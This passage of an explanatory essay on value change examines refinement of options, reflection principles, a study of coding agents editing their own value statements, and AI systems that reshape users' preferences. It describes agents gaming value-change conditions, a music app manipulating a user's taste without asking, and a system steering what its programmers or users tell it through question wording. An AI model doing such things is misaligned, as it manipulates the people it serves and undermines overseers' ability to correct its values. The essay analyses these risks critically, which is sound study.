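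An agent can sometimes avoid putting two values on one scale by refining its options into more specific ones. Ewan's friend asks what he thinks of her novel, which he dislikes. Telling her so scores 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and staying vague scores 2 and 6. He doesn't know how to weigh honesty against kindness, and may think it wrong to try. But "telling her" covers both a blunt text message, which scores 8 and −1, and a long talk over coffee about the next draft, which scores 8 and 7. The talk is at least as honest as his other options and kinder than all of them, so he should choose it no matter how he would have weighed the two values.

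In Levi's approach to Tomas's choice of career, by contrast, the agent considers different weights for a fixed set of options. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some chance of revealing an option like the talk over coffee, as long as the agent hasn't ruled such options out. The chance may be small. If the talk had scored only 5 for kindness, staying vague would still have been kinder, and Ewan would have had to weigh the two values or fall back on Levi's rule.

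### What refinement can't correct

In London and Mohseni's model, an agent specifies more precisely what it is already committed to. They say this is not a change of preference, and they set aside transformations like the one Clara expects. This refinement would therefore help the library program only if its mistake were vagueness. If the program values loans, it can learn to distinguish loans of novels from loans of textbooks, but refinement gives it no reason to stop caring about loans.

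Their reflection principle excludes the shortcut of gaining utility just by changing what the program values. Suppose the program now gives full shelves a utility of 0 and knows that some procedure would make it give them 40. Its current utility doesn't match its expected later one, so the theorem gives it no reason to undergo the procedure.

However, the principle doesn't exclude every empty change. Suppose talks and workshops are both worth 5 to the program, and somebody offers to alter its code based on a coin toss. Heads would make workshops worth 8 to it and talks 2, and tails would do the reverse. The expected utility of each event is still 5, so the condition holds, and the formula gives a gain of 3. But the program would learn nothing, and by its present values either event would still be worth 5. London and Mohseni's mathematics allows this case, although their interpretation of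 the model excludes it.

Armstrong's condition has the same gap. If the agent counted a coin toss as evidence about cakes and deaths, each would still have a 50% chance before the toss. The agent would expect 2 units from tossing the coin and 1.5 from leaving its values alone, so it would toss. Both conditions stop an agent from shifting its values in a direction it can predict, but neither distinguishes between learning and random change.

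The most promising procedure is therefore a combination. The library program should refine its options whenever this takes little computation, and it should stay uncertain about whether to value loans or learning. Somebody must also decide beforehand which experiences count as evidence about its values, and exclude coin tosses and answers that the program has arranged for itself.

### Coding agents that rewrite their stated values

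In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) let AI agents edit a written statement of their own values. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 5, a large language model, and repeatedly improved a program for solving a task. It worked in 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes, each starting from the code saved in the previous one.

At the start of every session, each agent read an instruction file that included a short list of values. Four of the lists came from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The openness list, for example, favoured bold changes, and the conservation list favoured proven methods. One comparison group read that it had no values, and another read irrelevant text of similar length. When the lists stayed fixed, agents with the openness list scored higher overall across six tasks than the group without values,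 and agents with the conservation list scored lower.

In a follow-up, Liang and colleagues let the agents revise their lists in every session and keep the revisions. They tested this on one task, a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, with ten runs for each starting list. The table gives the average final scores.

| Starting list | List stays fixed | Agent may edit the list |
|---|---|---|
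| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank to about a third, from 60,383 to 20,391. The only two statistically significant changes were that the best group got worse and the worst group got better.

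This result is weak evidence that agents with different terminal values, meaning things they want for their own sake, would converge if they were free to edit those values. The lists were text in a file, and the underlying model stayed the same. The agents' task was to raise a score, so they could treat a line about boldness as advice on how to raise it. In a preliminary reading, Liang and colleagues found that most of the edited lists had become specific to the task and several times longer, which suggests that the agents were using them as working notes.

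The scores also don't show that the values themselves moved to the middle. In another follow-up, the researchers rewrote the openness list as strict rules with the same priorities. The average score fell from 571,927 to 559,659, almost as far as when agents edited the list themselves. The rewritten list was longer than the original, as the edited lists were, so agents may have scored lower after editing because the text had grown rather than because they had become less open.

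### Systems that change what their users want

An AI system can also change the values of the people it serves. If its goal is to satisfy them, it can succeed by making them easier to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that designers shouldn't treat human preferences as a fixed target, because people form them partly through using technology. Their evidence includes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 US elections became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. Both results suggest that these systems affect more than what people read next, though neither shows a change in anyone's deepest values.

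Suppose Rosa's music app can play folk, which she values at 6 units an hour, or dance music, which she values at 3. If it plays dance music for a month, she will come to value dance music at 9 and folk at 4. Playing dance music instead of folk is then 3 units an hour worse by her present values and 5 units an hour better by her later ones. An app designed to maximize her eventual satisfaction will make the change without asking her.

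Kanwal and Tran discuss a model by Carroll and colleagues, in which a system's actions can alter the user's preferences as well as the world. Carroll and colleagues suggest a cautious criterion: a system may act only if every set of preferences in the model ranks the result at least as high as doing nothing. Under this criterion, the app couldn't switch Rosa to dance music, because her present values rank that below folk. But it also couldn't introduce her to difficult music that she would dislike at first and later be very glad to know. Doing nothing always meets the criterion, and Kanwal and Tran think it would often be the only option that does.

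Kanwal and Tran instead propose limits on how a system may influence people. One limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. For instance, a man may work long hours to support his family and then find that he never sees them. They would have the system help him revise his working hours. But as written, the limit covers only the amount of conflict, so a system could also meet it by making him care less about his family.

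Another limit is on how much the person would regret the outcome, judged by the preferences they end up with. Rosa's app easily stays within this limit, because she likes dance music by the end of the month. The limit has the same weakness as telling Clara that she'll be glad she had the child. Kanwal and Tran also want people's values to stay grounded in accurate beliefs and protected from manipulation, and most of the protection would have to come from those requirements.

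Hibbard recommends that an AI system judge events at one time by the values people have at another. If the app judged next month's music by what Rosa values today, it would gain nothing by changing her taste. But it would also ignore anything she learned about music in the meantime, so it would have the same fault as the library program with fixed values.

The app could ask Rosa which changes she would welcome, but the way it asks may affect her answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people liked a medical treatment better when they read how many patients survive than how many die, although the numbers were equivalent. An app that chooses its own wording could therefore steer what it learns about Rosa, much as Armstrong's agent could by choosing how to question its programmers.
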